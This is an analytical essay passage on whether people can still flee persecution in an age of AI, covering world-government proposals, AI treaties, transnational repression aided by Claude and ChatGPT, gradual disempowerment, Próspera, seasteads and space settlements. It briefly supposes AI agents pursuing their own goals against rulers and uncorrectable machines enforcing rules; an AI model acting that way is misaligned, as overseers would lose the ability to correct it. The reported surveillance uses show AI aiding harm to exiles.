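Several writers think a choice among communities could still be worth having under a single authority. Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), argue that markets and democracy are the best institutions for the far future, even with advanced AI. They picture a civilisation with many federated levels, where rules that cover more people are weaker. The widest level would set only the basic terms of peaceful relations, and local communities would govern themselves in many different ways. This resembles Nozick's framework, in which a central authority settles disputes and enforces the right to leave.

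Somin doubts that such limits would hold. He writes that central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have all gained power over time, especially during crises, and that politicians tend to defend local autonomy only when it suits their party.

AI might help keep exit possible under a single world authority, because the methods that could preserve a tyranny could also preserve a bill of rights. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except approved sources of change, such as elections. Founders could use the same methods to protect a right to move between provinces, so that the machines guarding internal borders would refuse any order to close them.

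The machines would still have to interpret that right in cases the founders never imagined, such as whether a mother may take her children out of a strict religious province against their father's wishes, or whether a province may refuse newcomers when its housing is full. A court that decides such a case wrongly can reverse itself later, but if the machines decided wrongly and nobody could correct them, the error would remain in force for as long as the order lasted.

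Goldstein and Salib are less worried than Finnveden and colleagues about reaching a single AI-backed world authority. They write that no institution has ever had the uncontested dominance that the lock-in argument assumes, and that elections, separate branches of government and individual rights exist partly to prevent it. They see no obvious reason why the many groups in a liberal society would agree to give one body such power forever. Finnveden and colleagues' reason is that rivals who do not trust each other could build AI systems to enforce a compromise. Goldstein and Salib reply that contracts, elections and laws already let people make binding promises of varying strength and length, and that it is unclear why anyone would prefer an almost unbreakable one.

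They also doubt that rulers could rely on AI to hold down a population, because AI agents might have their own goals and come into conflict with the rulers. And if Bostrom is right that destructive weapons will become cheap, leaders may have more to fear from ordinary citizens. That fear would restrain them much as fear of revolt restrained Hume's Chinese emperor, though more crudely.

These are good reasons to think that liberal countries would not choose a singleton in normal times. They are weaker if one side wins a world war with the help of AI, or if a catastrophe frightens voters so much that they demand protection whatever they must give up for it. Goldstein and Salib are right that lock-in depends on politics as well as technology, but in emergencies people have often given up freedoms that they would have defended a year earlier.

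### AI treaties and the position in October 2026

A treaty that controls only AI development would be much narrower than a world government. The Chemical Weapons Convention binds 193 states but leaves them free to decide whom to admit and which religions to allow. Similarly, inspectors under an AI treaty might count advanced chips and check large data centres while every country kept its own laws on speech, marriage and asylum. In the terms of the refuge formula, governments would act together on dangerous AI but still decide separately about dissenters. Somin prefers such limited agreements and cites the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which cut the pollution that was destroying the ozone layer.

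Such a treaty could still restrict exit. A researcher who knew how to build a forbidden system would be a danger in any country outside the agreement, so governments might stop her from emigrating. Britain similarly forbade skilled artisans to emigrate until 1824 to keep its manufacturing methods from competitors. Inspectors might also need powers to search offices and read messages, which officials could later use for other purposes. Somin warns that global institutions with enough power can become a world state without being called one, which makes voters less likely to notice.

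People have long predicted a world state. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) quotes the political scientist Alexander Wendt, who called one "inevitable". Somin thinks it highly unlikely any time soon, and current events support him. As of early October 2026, no international body could license, inspect or halt AI development worldwide. The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue on AI governance in August 2025, but neither can give orders to a government or a company.

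The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have only begun to talk. In September 2026, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that they would open a channel for AI incidents and hold regular discussions, with the next exchange due by November. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police".

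A binding agreement between Washington and Beijing would affect AI developers more than anyone else, because the two countries have most of the leading companies and could pressure governments that sheltered a banned project. It would not by itself stop a Chinese dissident from living in New York, but he would be in danger if one government offered to return the other's critics in exchange for cooperation on AI.

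## How AI could weaken exit while many states remain

A Chinese dissident in New York may be in danger even if the American and Chinese governments don't cooperate. Lyngaas reports in *A Chinese official's use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation* that Chinese operators allegedly posed as American immigration officials and warned a dissident in the United States that their public statements had broken the law. OpenAI discovered the campaign because a Chinese law enforcement official had been using ChatGPT to keep a record of it.

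Transnational repression is a government's threats or violence against its critics living abroad. It weakens exit even in a world of nearly 200 states, because a government may still be able to reach people who have left. AI makes such repression cheaper. It may also lead separate governments to make the same decision about the same person, and give rulers less reason to care who leaves.

### Getting out

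Louis XIV needed navy ships and searches on the Seine to stop Huguenots from leaving, but a modern government can stop a particular person with a database entry. A Russian law of April 2023 bars men from leaving the country once a call-up notice appears in an online register, whether or not they have read it.

Governments can also strand people who have already left. In September 2023 Belarus stopped its embassies from renewing passports, so an exile whose passport runs out must go home or live without one. In 2024 Hong Kong cancelled the passports of six activists living in Britain. Host countries can repair some of this damage by issuing travel papers. The League of Nations' refugee commissioner, Fridtjof Nansen, introduced such papers in 1922 for Russians whom the Soviet government had stripped of citizenship, and recognised refugees can still get similar papers from their hosts. But these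 don't help someone stuck in a country that does not recognise her as a refugee.

Many of the fugitives in this history used false identities. Ellen Craft posed as a sick planter, and Luther as a knight called Junker Georg. Biometric checks, which compare a traveller's face or fingerprints with a stored record, make this much harder. In October 2025 the European Union began recording the faces and fingerprints of most short-stay visitors from outside the Union. It aimed to catch people who overstay, but the checks would also catch a refugee who uses a false name because she can't get a visa in her own.

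Cameras also give dissenters less time to leave the country. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) describes a pensioner in Astrakhan, in southern Russia, who wrote "No to War" on buildings in red marker. The authorities identified him from surveillance footage, and a court restricted his freedom for three years. With facial recognition and linked databases, officials can work out afterwards who did something and whom they met. Someone who has written a slogan cannot know whether she will already be on a watchlist when she reaches the airport.

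The police of 196 countries share information through Interpol, so a person who flees abroad can be detained at a border far from home. A member government can ask Interpol to issue a Red Notice, which asks police worldwide to find a person and hold them for extradition. *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026) linked 11 detentions or unlawful deportations in 2025 to Interpol notices. The task force that reviews the requests has 45 staff for more than 10,000 Red Notices a year, or about one per staff member every working day, and Interpol's rules generally presume that a request is reasonable.

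After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Interpol added checks on Russian requests, but leaked documents show that it still approved 90% of them. About half of the people who complained got their notices removed. People with strong cases are more likely to complain, so this does not mean that half of all Russian requests were political. Corrections can also be slow. Police in Croatia detained the Turkmen activist Aya Niyazova on a Red Notice in 2022, and Polish border guards detained her on the same notice in 2025. Interpol cancelled it only in 2026.

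### Watching people abroad

Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan of Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, recorded 126 incidents of transnational repression in 2025. That is slightly more than the average of about 115 a year since 2014. At least 54 governments were responsible for the 1,375 incidents recorded over the whole period, which took place in 107 countries.

These figures cover only direct physical acts, such as killings, kidnappings, detentions and deportations. They leave out hacked phones, online threats and pressure on relatives, the methods AI is most likely to affect, so we can learn little about AI from a fairly steady count. The uncounted repression may be large. CIVICUS Lens' *Transnational repression* cites investigative journalists' interviews with 105 Chinese exiles whom the authorities had targeted in 23 countries. Half had relatives in China whom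 officials questioned or intimidated, often within hours of a protest abroad. Because the journalists chose people who were already targets, the share among all Chinese exiles is probably lower.

Most evidence of how governments use AI against exiles comes from the companies that sell the AI. The table lists operations that used Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes these operations and identifies who ran them.

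| Operators | What they used Claude for | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| Religious affairs intelligence unit in China | Writing dossiers, with thousands of investigations a month | Catholic cardinals in Asia, Taiwan's Presbyterian Church, Tibetan exiles, Falun Gong |
| Possibly a contractor for Chinese state security | Profiling people from over 100 WhatsApp groups and recruiting informants in Syrian Arabic | Uyghurs in Syria |
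| Iranian government unit | Analysing hundreds of thousands of posts and choosing 39 accounts to monitor | Opponents of the Iranian government |
| Commercial surveillance company | Sorting social media users by location and political loyalty | People in Iran, the Persian Gulf and the diaspora |

Anthropic stopped the company in the last row at the pilot stage and found no evidence that it had used the later stages of its system on real people. OpenAI has published similar cases. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who edited progress reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. The campaign employed at least hundreds of people. The *June 2026 Threat Report* describes a China-linked group that wanted insulting comments about Li Ying, an exiled dissident known as "Teacher Li".

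These companies choose which cases to publish, and they cannot see what governments do with other firms' models. The published cases therefore show that governments use AI in this way, but not how often.

Nearly all the operations Anthropic found targeted groups that the same governments had pursued for years. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says AI is making surveillance cheaper rather than changing whom governments target. ECNL's *How AI is powering transnational repression* (2026) describes a dramatic increase in the scale and severity of such repression.

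AI could greatly weaken exit just by reducing the labor that surveillance takes. Most exiles used to be safe partly because they were not worth the trouble of watching. Several governments pursued Mazzini, but he was famous, and no nineteenth-century state could have followed every ordinary emigrant with dissenting opinions. The Chinese unit in the table once had many teams of analysts. With Claude, a single office did the work, and its targets included private citizens as well as cardinals.

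Governments can also spy on exiles through their phones. Between 2011 and 2023, at least 74 countries bought commercial spyware, which secretly reads what is on a phone, according to an American intelligence assessment quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *“Transnational Repression” and U.S. Policy*. The assessment also predicted that governments would probably use generative AI against people abroad. Governments have since used it to monitor and harass exiles, but nobody knows how often an AI-written dossier leads to a kidnapping or a forced return.

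Surveillance abroad also affects people who are still at home. In the first section's invented example, a person with a 60% chance of getting away for good left, because leaving was worth 30 and staying 20. Suppose the government monitors exiles and questions their parents, so that life abroad is worth 80 instead of 100. If being caught is still worth −50 and the attempt still costs 10, leaving is worth

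0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 50 − 10 = 18

which is less than 20, so the person stays, although the border is no harder to cross.

### When many states decide as one

In November 2024 the Ugandan opposition politician Kizza Besigye went to a book launch in Nairobi and disappeared. Kenya denied any part in it. Six months later its foreign minister admitted that Kenyan law enforcement had helped Ugandan agents take him back to Uganda, where he is on trial for treason. Officials defended the operation by pointing to trade between the two countries.

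Southeast Asia and East Africa accounted for 69 of the 126 incidents in 2025, largely because governments there helped each other. In February 2025 Thailand deported 40 Uyghur men to China after holding them for more than a decade. A Thai minister said this avoided "retaliation from China". Thailand also let Vietnamese police into its immigration centres to press Vietnamese detainees to go home.

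Democracies rarely help foreign security services directly, but they can help them indirectly by deporting dissidents. The United States deported two Russians, a dissident and an army deserter, and Russia arrested both on arrival. The United States also sent dozens of asylum seekers back to Iran, including Christian converts and people who had joined protests against the government. A legal aid group says American officials first let Iranian consular staff visit the detainees and urge them to return. Deportations like these make threats from people posing as American immigration officers more frightening.

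Pressure on a host does not always work. Pousadela attended a human rights conference in Buenos Aires in August 2026 and describes it in *Transnational Repression* (2026). The city legislature cancelled the venue days before the conference opened, after the Chinese ambassador complained to the Argentine government about Uyghur speakers. The organisers found another venue and the conference went ahead.

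Governments can cooperate in all these ways without AI, but shared data makes cooperation routine. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose members include China, Russia and several Central Asian states, keeps a joint database of people they regard as terrorists, separatists or extremists. A critic on such a list can come to the attention of other member states even if no ambassador complains.

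Liberal countries share data too. European states have compared asylum seekers' fingerprints since 2003, and normally only one of them examines each claim. This is meant to stop people from applying in one country after another, and many voters think it is fair. But it also means that an applicant gets roughly one chance across some thirty countries.

The first section used *c* for the chance that all governments act as one. Suppose that a hundred states each have a 5% chance of tolerating a particular dissenter. If *c* is 0.2, the chance that at least one will take her in is 81%. If shared watchlists and data agreements raise *c* to 0.6, that chance drops to 43%, although all hundred states still exist.

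Dependence on the same few AI suppliers could raise *c* without any agreement between governments. Suppose five countries each wrongly reject a genuine refugee's asylum claim 30% of the time. If they judge independently, the chance that all five reject her is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If all five use the same software and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is 30%. The actual chance would fall between these figures because officials can overrule the software, though busy ones often may not.

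So far, governments are known to share mainly surveillance equipment. Global Voices reports that China, Russia, Iran, Belarus, Venezuela and others sell each other AI tools for repression, and that Western technology also circulates among them. A Russian bank has offered its language models to countries in the Global South, promising to respect "local values", though Global Voices doubts that Russia will become a major supplier. Chinese models are more widely available. Anyone can download and modify them, but their makers have trained them not to answer questions about the Tiananmen Square protests. Foreign developers who build on these models may unintentionally pass on Chinese censorship.

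A few powerful suppliers could also protect dissenters by refusing to help their persecutors. Anthropic banned every account in its surveillance cases, and OpenAI's models would not write personal attacks on Li Ying. But this protection is limited. When ChatGPT refused to plan an operation against the Japanese prime minister, the Chinese operators apparently went ahead without it. In Mali, a consultant for the security authorities used Claude to build a system for intercepting communications on all the country's mobile networks, and the government then ran it on its own computers with other models. Models that anyone can download make a supplier's refusal less effective, but they also make it harder for one supplier to impose its mistakes on everybody.

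### Rulers who need fewer people

Turgot hoped that the ease of escape would restrain rulers, which assumed that they would be sorry to lose people. States that offered refuge often wanted people too, as Prussia did when it recruited skilled Huguenots.

AI could weaken both motives. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their people fairly well mainly because they depend on them to work, pay taxes and staff the army and police. A government that needs educated workers builds schools, and one that needs willing soldiers may have to extend the vote. Even a dictator needs guards, who come from the population he rules and may refuse an order.

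If AI systems did most of the work, governments could fund themselves by taxing AI profits, and machines could do much of the policing. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", such as oil producers that need little tax from their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them. People could lose most of their influence without any machine rebelling, as governments and companies replaced them with cheaper machines one job at a time.

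Competition between states would speed up the process, because a government that kept relying on people could fall behind its rivals. Kant expected this rivalry to make rulers loosen their restrictions, but if Kulveit and colleagues are right, it would push rulers to rely less on their subjects.

In the formula for how departures affect pressure for reform, *b* is how much more seriously a government takes its remaining critics because others have left. If *b* is 0 and a fifth of the critics leave, pressure falls from 1 to 0.8, even if the leavers were no more active than the rest. AI could lower *b*, because a worker whom a machine can replace cannot bargain by threatening to emigrate, as a Swedish farm labourer could in 1890 when he might leave for America.

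Host countries would also gain less from admitting refugees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a refugee pays 12,000 a year in tax and uses public services that cost 9,000. If automation lowers her wages and her tax falls to 6,000, she costs the state 3,000 more than she pays. A country that AI had made rich could easily afford this, but it would have to admit her out of principle or sympathy.

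Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment, which would affect exit differently. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even grow richer while losing influence. They could afford to move, but their departure would put no pressure on anyone. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, and many could not afford to move.

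A ruler who does not need people might let dissenters go freely. Exit would then protect the people who left but would not restrain the ruler. In February 2023 Nicaragua put 222 political prisoners on a plane to Washington and stripped them of citizenship, which suggests that its government did not think it needed them. Such rulers may still pursue exiles, however. Intelligence officials have since warned a Nicaraguan journalist in Costa Rica that his life was in danger. Turkmenistan relies largely on gas exports, yet it stops many citizens from travelling and has misused Interpol against opponents abroad. Rulers pursue exiles because of what they say, and automation would not remove that motive.

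### Would governments still depend on their citizens?

Goldstein and Salib think the comparison with oil states is mistaken. In the economic literature, a rentier state's income comes from outside the domestic economy, and only a few people are needed to collect it. The typical oil state owns its oil and can sell it without anyone's consent. If private citizens owned the AI systems, the government would depend on their taxes, and they could threaten to stop production, much as workers can strike today. Norway has large oil revenues, and its government still answers to voters.

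Goldstein and Salib argue that if many people lost their jobs, a majority would vote to tax AI and share the proceeds. People would then own more of the AI and remain the economy's main customers, so companies would still produce what people wanted.

This reply is strong for democracies, and Goldstein and Salib limit their claim to them. But most dissenters who need a refuge are fleeing governments that do not hold free elections. A dictatorship that owned the country's AI would be much more like an oil state, and the fear of losing people would have been most useful in dictatorships.

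Human labour might also stay valuable even if AI could do every job better. Suppose an hour of computing could produce either research worth $1,000 or translation worth $50, and a person could produce only translation worth $20 an hour. While computing is scarce, its owners will use it for research and leave translation to people, which economists call comparative advantage. Some customers may also keep preferring human nurses or teachers and, as they grow richer, pay more for them.

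Goldstein and Salib concede that this could fail. Once there was enough computing power for all the valuable research, AI would take over the translation too, and wages would fall. Wages would also fall if AI competed with people for the energy and land needed to live. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalls, rulers may need workers for a long time yet. No government today gets most of its revenue from taxing AI, so this part of the argument is still a forecast.

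### Cheaper moves and rival hosts

AI can help refugees too. The Chinese operator in the Syrian case spoke no Arabic, and Claude translated his targets' replies as they arrived. A refugee can use the same tool to talk to a landlord or a doctor on her first day. Chatbots can also explain asylum rules and help draft a statement for people who cannot afford a lawyer, though a detail the chatbot invents could ruin a claim. Remote work lets some exiles keep an income when they move, but a government that watches the internet may be able to trace them through that work.

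In the example of the monitored exile, leaving was worth 18 and staying was worth 20. If cheaper translation and legal help cut the cost of the attempt from 10 to 5, leaving is worth 23 and the person goes. Whether cheaper help outweighs monitoring will differ from person to person. A software engineer with savings may find it easier to leave than before, while a farmer's daughter whose parents live under police watch may find it harder.

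Rivalry between states may do more to keep refuges open. After Edward Snowden leaked secret American surveillance files in 2013, the United States cancelled his passport while he was abroad, and Russia gave him asylum. Russia had little interest in his cause but did not want to help the United States, and many of Russia's critics live safely in the European Union for similar reasons. AI does not remove these rivalries and may intensify them.

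Host states can also choose to protect exiles. Spain gave asylum in 2026 to two Salvadoran lawyers whom El Salvador had pursued through Interpol. In October 2025 French police protected a Russian who publicises abuses in his country's prisons, moving him between safe houses until they could arrest the suspects in a possible plot to kill him. Few exiles get that much help. Citizen Lab's *How to Combat Transnational Repression* (2026) cites researchers who found that legal immunity, limits on courts' jurisdiction and diplomatic interests make it hard to hold perpetrators of transnational repression to account. Canada once refused to return people for escaping slavery, but Citizen Lab's *Transnational Repression in the Age of Upheaval* (2026) argues that the country's pursuit of closer ties with autocracies and its uncritical embrace of AI put exiles there at risk.

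Thailand detained 40 Uyghur men for more than ten years and then deported them, even though safer countries had offered to take them. The United States later imposed visa restrictions on the Thai officials responsible, which may make other governments hesitate to do the same.

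## Charter cities, seasteads, space settlements and online communities as new refuges

Most of the refuges in this history belonged to existing governments, which could close them or trade them away. Since the late 2000s, economists, libertarians and programmers have proposed making new ones: cities with their own laws, homes on the open sea, settlements in space, and communities that live mostly online. A new refuge helps a persecuted person only if she can afford to get there, if whoever commands the police there will protect her, and if the host country cannot easily withdraw its permission. She may also want to leave later, and her ideas need a way to reach the country she left.

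### Romer's charter cities

The American economist Paul Romer proposed charter cities in a talk in 2009. A poor country would set aside empty land and write a charter, the rules for a new city, before anyone moved in. A foreign government with trusted courts would enforce the rules. Romer suggested, for example, that Canada could do this at Guantánamo Bay, the American naval base in Cuba. Nobody would have to live in the city, so everyone there would have chosen its rules.

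Romer had Hong Kong in mind. Huge numbers of people moved there from mainland China to live under British-run courts, and he argued that the city's success encouraged China to open its own special economic zones from 1980. His plan needs a foreign guarantor to stop the host country from changing the rules once people have moved in. But a host that accepts one gives up control of part of its territory, which looks to many people like a return to colonial rule.

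Honduras adopted the idea in 2011 but never found a foreign government to act as guarantor. Romer expected to lead a commission overseeing the new zones. He withdrew in 2012 after the government made a deal with investors without telling him.

### Próspera in Honduras

Honduran institutions have repeatedly reversed each other's decisions on the zones. The table is based on the *Decision on Preliminary Objections under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025), a ruling by arbitrators at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes. The information about the judges' removal comes from Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), an article strongly opposed to the zones.

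| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 2011 | Congress allows special development regions |
| October 2012 | The Supreme Court strikes the law down |
| December 2012 | Congress removes the four constitutional judges who opposed it |
| 2013 | Congress amends the constitution and passes a new law on zones, known as ZEDEs |
| 2014 | The Supreme Court upholds the new law |
| December 2017 | A government-appointed committee approves Próspera, on the island of Roatán |
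| April 2022 | A new Congress repeals the law |
| September 2024 | The Supreme Court rules that the zones were unconstitutional from the start |

Próspera is the project of an American company, Honduras Próspera, whose *Claimants' Memorial* (2025) describes the company as selling "governance-as-a-service". Residents pay the company a fee for running the zone, and it also develops and sells land. The charter provided for the zone to have its own police, prosecutors and prisons, and for private arbitrators to settle disputes. Honduras kept control of defence, foreign relations, elections and passports.

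This division of powers would have left a refugee in Próspera exposed. She would have landed at a Honduran airport, and her own government would have sent its extradition request to the Honduran capital. Honduras also had an army, while the zone relied on guards. Even the company concedes, in its account of its mistreatment, that the state stopped short of forcing the zone to close.

Honduras had promised several times not to change the rules. Under the 2013 law, investors with a stability agreement would keep the law's protection for at least ten years if Congress repealed it. In a later treaty with Kuwait, Honduras promised investors fifty years. Honduras Próspera argues that the fifty years cover American investors too, because their own trade treaty entitles them to the best terms Honduras gives anyone else. But the stability agreement that the company signed in 2021 lasts only until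 2064 or until ten years after a repeal, whichever comes first. Because Congress repealed the law in April 2022, the agreement would run out in April 2032.

In December 2022 the company took Honduras to arbitration, and it later put its losses at $10.7 billion, about a third of the country's yearly output. Honduras replied that the company should have gone to Honduran courts first. The arbitrators rejected this in February 2025, because the trade treaty makes investors give up local lawsuits before they can start arbitration. Honduras had left the arbitration centre in August 2024, but the case continued, and the country rejoined two years later under a new president, Nasry Asfura. By then the company had cut its claim to about $1.63 billion. El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026) quotes an arbitration expert who expects a decision in 2028.

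The zone's legal position remains unclear. On 15 September 2026 a Próspera official allegedly swore in a "civil prosecutor" for the zone, and six days later the attorney general's office accused both men of treason, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026). Próspera said it was not a party to the complaint and proposed talks. The attorney general was willing to listen, but said he had to enforce the 2024 ruling that the zones were unconstitutional. The judges had agreed on that unanimously but split eight to seven on whether to cancel the zones retroactively, according to El Heraldo's *La PGR espera que Próspera busque conciliación con el Estado de Honduras*. At the end of October the zone's businesses were still operating, but without the legal framework that had attracted them, according to La Prensa's *El futuro de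 las Zedes sigue pendiente de una solución legal*.

### Who went to Próspera

Libre Mercado's *Honduras, contra las cuerdas por violar la promesa de autonomía* (2025), a sympathetic account, reports more than 1,700 residents from over 40 countries, 950 jobs and about 276 companies in Próspera. Erick Brimen, the company's chief executive, claims about 600 companies and 3,500 jobs at the peak. Libre Mercado also reports that the zone had attracted about $500 million by 2025. In its own filing, the company said it had raised over $166 million and was on track to invest $500 million by 2025, so the larger figure may be a plan later reported as a result.

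People and companies came to Próspera for low taxes and light regulation. Personal income tax was 5% and company tax 1%, and the newcomers included cryptocurrency investors and clinics offering experimental medicine. Some of them no doubt object on principle to how other countries regulate medicine, but nobody seems to have moved there to escape persecution. The zone also offered little to many people who might need a refuge, because Honduran criminal law still applied there, including a total ban on abortion.

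Poor Hondurans could work in Próspera, since by law 90% of its workers had to be Honduran. Relations with Crawfish Rock, the village next door, were difficult. In 2020 villagers protested that nobody had consulted them before the zone arrived, according to *Torna l'offensiva per privatizzare intere porzioni del Paese*, published by PeaceLink, another opponent of the zones. The company says that it brought the village running water and English classes, and that 40% of the community depends on the zone. Both accounts may be accurate. Romer's idea that everyone chooses the new rules does not help people who already live beside the site.

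The arbitration also shows that a charter city's guarantees protect investors better than dissidents. An American investor can wait until 2028 and perhaps receive compensation. If Honduras had deported a dissident in 2022, she would have had no claim under the trade treaty, and compensation in 2028 would have come too late to keep her safe.

### Enclaves that did shelter dissenters

Foreign-run cities have protected dissenters when a foreign power actually controlled the use of force there. In 1903 the Qing government wanted to execute two revolutionary writers, Zhang Binglin and Zou Rong, who were living in Shanghai's International Settlement, a district that foreigners governed. The foreign authorities refused to hand them over and tried them in the Settlement, where they were sentenced to three and two years in prison respectively. Zou died in prison, but Zhang lived until 1936. Between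 1938 and 1941 some 17,000 Jewish refugees from Nazi-ruled Europe reached Shanghai, largely because they could land without a visa.

British Hong Kong took in far more people fleeing Communist China, and in 1989 sympathisers there smuggled leaders of the Tiananmen protests out of the mainland. But Britain had acquired Hong Kong by war, and for most of its rule it gave residents almost no vote. When it agreed to return the city to China, Beijing promised that Hong Kong's way of life would not change for fifty years after 1997. In 2020, with 27 years left, Beijing imposed a national security law, and courts in Hong Kong have since imprisoned critics who would once have been safe there.

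### Homes on the open sea

Friedman and Taylor (2012) argue in *Seasteading* that charter cities will rarely succeed because they need a government's consent. If governments were good enough to give up power voluntarily, they say, nobody would need the reform. They would rather use technology to change the conditions that governments work under. Railways once opened land in the American West to settlers, and floating platforms could open the ocean to seasteads, which are permanent, self-governing communities at sea.

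People on seasteads could also take their homes with them. If a government on land raises the tax on a house by 1,000 a year, buyers will pay about 20,000 less for it at an interest rate of 5%, so the owner loses the money whether she stays or sells. A floating house keeps its value because its owner can tow it to another jurisdiction. This would have mattered to the religious emigrants of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, who often had to sell their farms quickly and cheaply. A bad government at sea would lose its people and, in a passage quoted by Offsetting Behaviour (2012), die "without being overthrown violently".

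Friedman and Taylor concede that jobs and relationships keep people in place more than houses do, so movable homes would have only a minor effect on competition between governments. They expect businesses to move more readily. They also estimate that space on an early seastead would cost about as much as space in a large American city, far more than most refugees could afford.

Some supporters of seasteading had refuge in mind. *Prospect* reported that seasteads might become havens for polygamous Mormons or for gay people fleeing sharia law. *Atlas Swam* (Steinberg, Nyman and Caraccioli, 2012) places the movement in a longer tradition of libertarian plans for islands and oceans.

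The best-known test of seasteading took place in early 2019, when Chad Elwartowski, an American bitcoin trader, and his Thai partner, Supranee Thepdet, lived briefly in a cabin on a floating pillar. It stood 14 nautical miles off Phuket, outside Thailand's 12-mile territorial sea. The authorities accused them of threatening Thai sovereignty, a crime punishable by death or life imprisonment, and revoked his visa (Wongcha-um, 2019). The couple had already left. On 22 April about 300 naval personnel arrived with three vessels to remove the cabin, which the navy also called a hazard to shipping, according to The Maritime Executive's *Thai Navy Tows Away "Seasteading" Platform* (2019). In a post quoted by Doherty (2019), Elwartowski called the charge "ridiculous" because the couple had only lived on a floating house.

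Thailand had a legal argument for removing the cabin. Under the law of the sea, a coastal state controls the building of certain installations up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. Beyond that, a seastead that counts as a ship must fly a country's flag and obey its laws, and any navy may board a ship without a flag. A community at sea that avoids every state's law therefore has no state to defend it.

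Sailing under a Dutch flag helped one group of moral dissenters. The doctor Rebecca Gomperts founded Women on Waves in 1999 to sail to countries that banned abortion, take women into international waters and give them abortion pills under Dutch law. Her ship visited Poland in 2003. In 2004 Portugal sent warships to keep it out, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled that this had violated the group's freedom of expression. The women needed to be at sea for only a few hours, so they did not have to be rich or give up their lives at home. The ships treated few women, but they made the bans front-page news. Portugal legalised abortion by referendum in 2007, though a long domestic campaign probably mattered much more than the ship.

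### The law in space

Space settlers would be further from any navy, but they would remain under national jurisdiction. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory on the Moon or the planets. Under the treaty, the state that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over the craft and the people aboard, in space or on a celestial body. States must also authorise and supervise what their private companies do in space. A Chinese dissident at a Chinese base on the Moon would therefore still be under Chinese authority.

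She might try to defect to another country's base. A second agreement, from 1968, requires states to return crew members who come down on their territory because of an accident, an emergency or an unintended landing. It doesn't mention people who arrive on purpose, so a host might have some discretion to let her stay.

In 2020 the terms of service for Starlink, the internet service run by Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, described Mars as "a free planet" over which no Earth-based government has authority. But a customer contract cannot override a treaty, and the United States could stop the launches as long as settlers depended on rockets from American soil.

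### Air, asteroids and distance

The astrobiologist Charles Cockell thinks settlements in space would tend towards tyranny. In *Extraterrestrial Liberty* (2013) and other works, he points out that someone must make the air. A dissident on Earth can at least go and live in a forest, but on Mars she could stay outside only until her oxygen ran out, after about eight hours in present spacesuits. Whoever runs the air supply can threaten everyone and defend strict discipline as a safety measure, often correctly.

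Leaving a Mars settlement would be hard too. The journey between Earth and Mars takes six to nine months, and the planets line up well for it only about every 26 months. Someone who decided to leave just after a launch period ended would wait about two years and still need the rocket's owner to sell her a seat.

Cockell proposes having several independent producers of air and other necessities, so that an unpopular resident would lose her air only if all of them cut her off. Dutch history offers some encouragement. Much of the country would have flooded without shared dykes and pumps, yet landholders governed these through local water boards, and the Dutch Republic became Europe's leading refuge. But a farmer who quarrelled with his water board could walk to the next town.

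The political scientist Daniel Deudney raises a different objection to space settlement in *Dark Skies* (2020), arguing that expansion into space would make catastrophe on Earth more likely. Technology that can deflect an asteroid away from Earth can also steer one towards it. A state that controlled the space around Earth could dominate everybody below, and distant settlements might grow into hostile powers that no shared institution could restrain. He would put off colonisation until people govern Earth much better. If he is right, the exit of a few thousand settlers would endanger billions of people who could not leave.

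The best argument for space as a refuge is distance. Ramsahoye (2026) points out in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* that mountains protected Tibetan Buddhism for centuries, and that the sea still protects the people of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean. The nearest star is 4.2 light years away, so a government on Earth would wait more than eight years for a settlement there to answer an order. But distance would also protect a cruel settlement from outside pressure, and it could make local lock-in last for thousands of years.

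Distance would help founders much more than later refugees. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, far faster than any built so far, would take 42 years to reach the nearest star, so a dissenter who left at 30 would arrive at 72. Her children would grow up in a place they had not chosen and could not realistically leave.

### If settlers take the same AI with them

Space settlements would probably rely on AI to run their air, power and repairs. If they all used copies of one system with the same instructions, distance would protect dissenters much less, because every settlement might judge a dissenter the same way. Having many settlements to choose from would then not improve her chances of finding refuge. Similarly, countries that screened refugees with the same software could all make the same mistake.

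The copies might drift apart over the centuries as they met different problems, though the resets and voting described in *AGI and Lock-in* are meant to prevent this. Diversity among settlements therefore depends largely on whether groups with different values and different AI systems can leave. If one authority controls the launches, it can refuse anyone whose AI it has not approved.

A shared system would also make Cockell's problem worse, because three air suppliers running the same software might all obey the same order. The system that adjusts the oxygen in each room would also have data on who was in it. Ramsahoye describes two other ways AI could close a settlement. It could screen every incoming message, or it could shape people so that they never want to leave. The second is speculative, but a community shaped that way would have no dissenters to rescue.

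Space settlements with separate governments could still share technical systems. For example, they might agree to use the same well-tested program to control air pressure while writing their own laws on religion and speech. Sharing the program would be dangerous only if whoever controlled its updates could also decide how people lived.

### Srinivasan's network state and Alexander's archipelago

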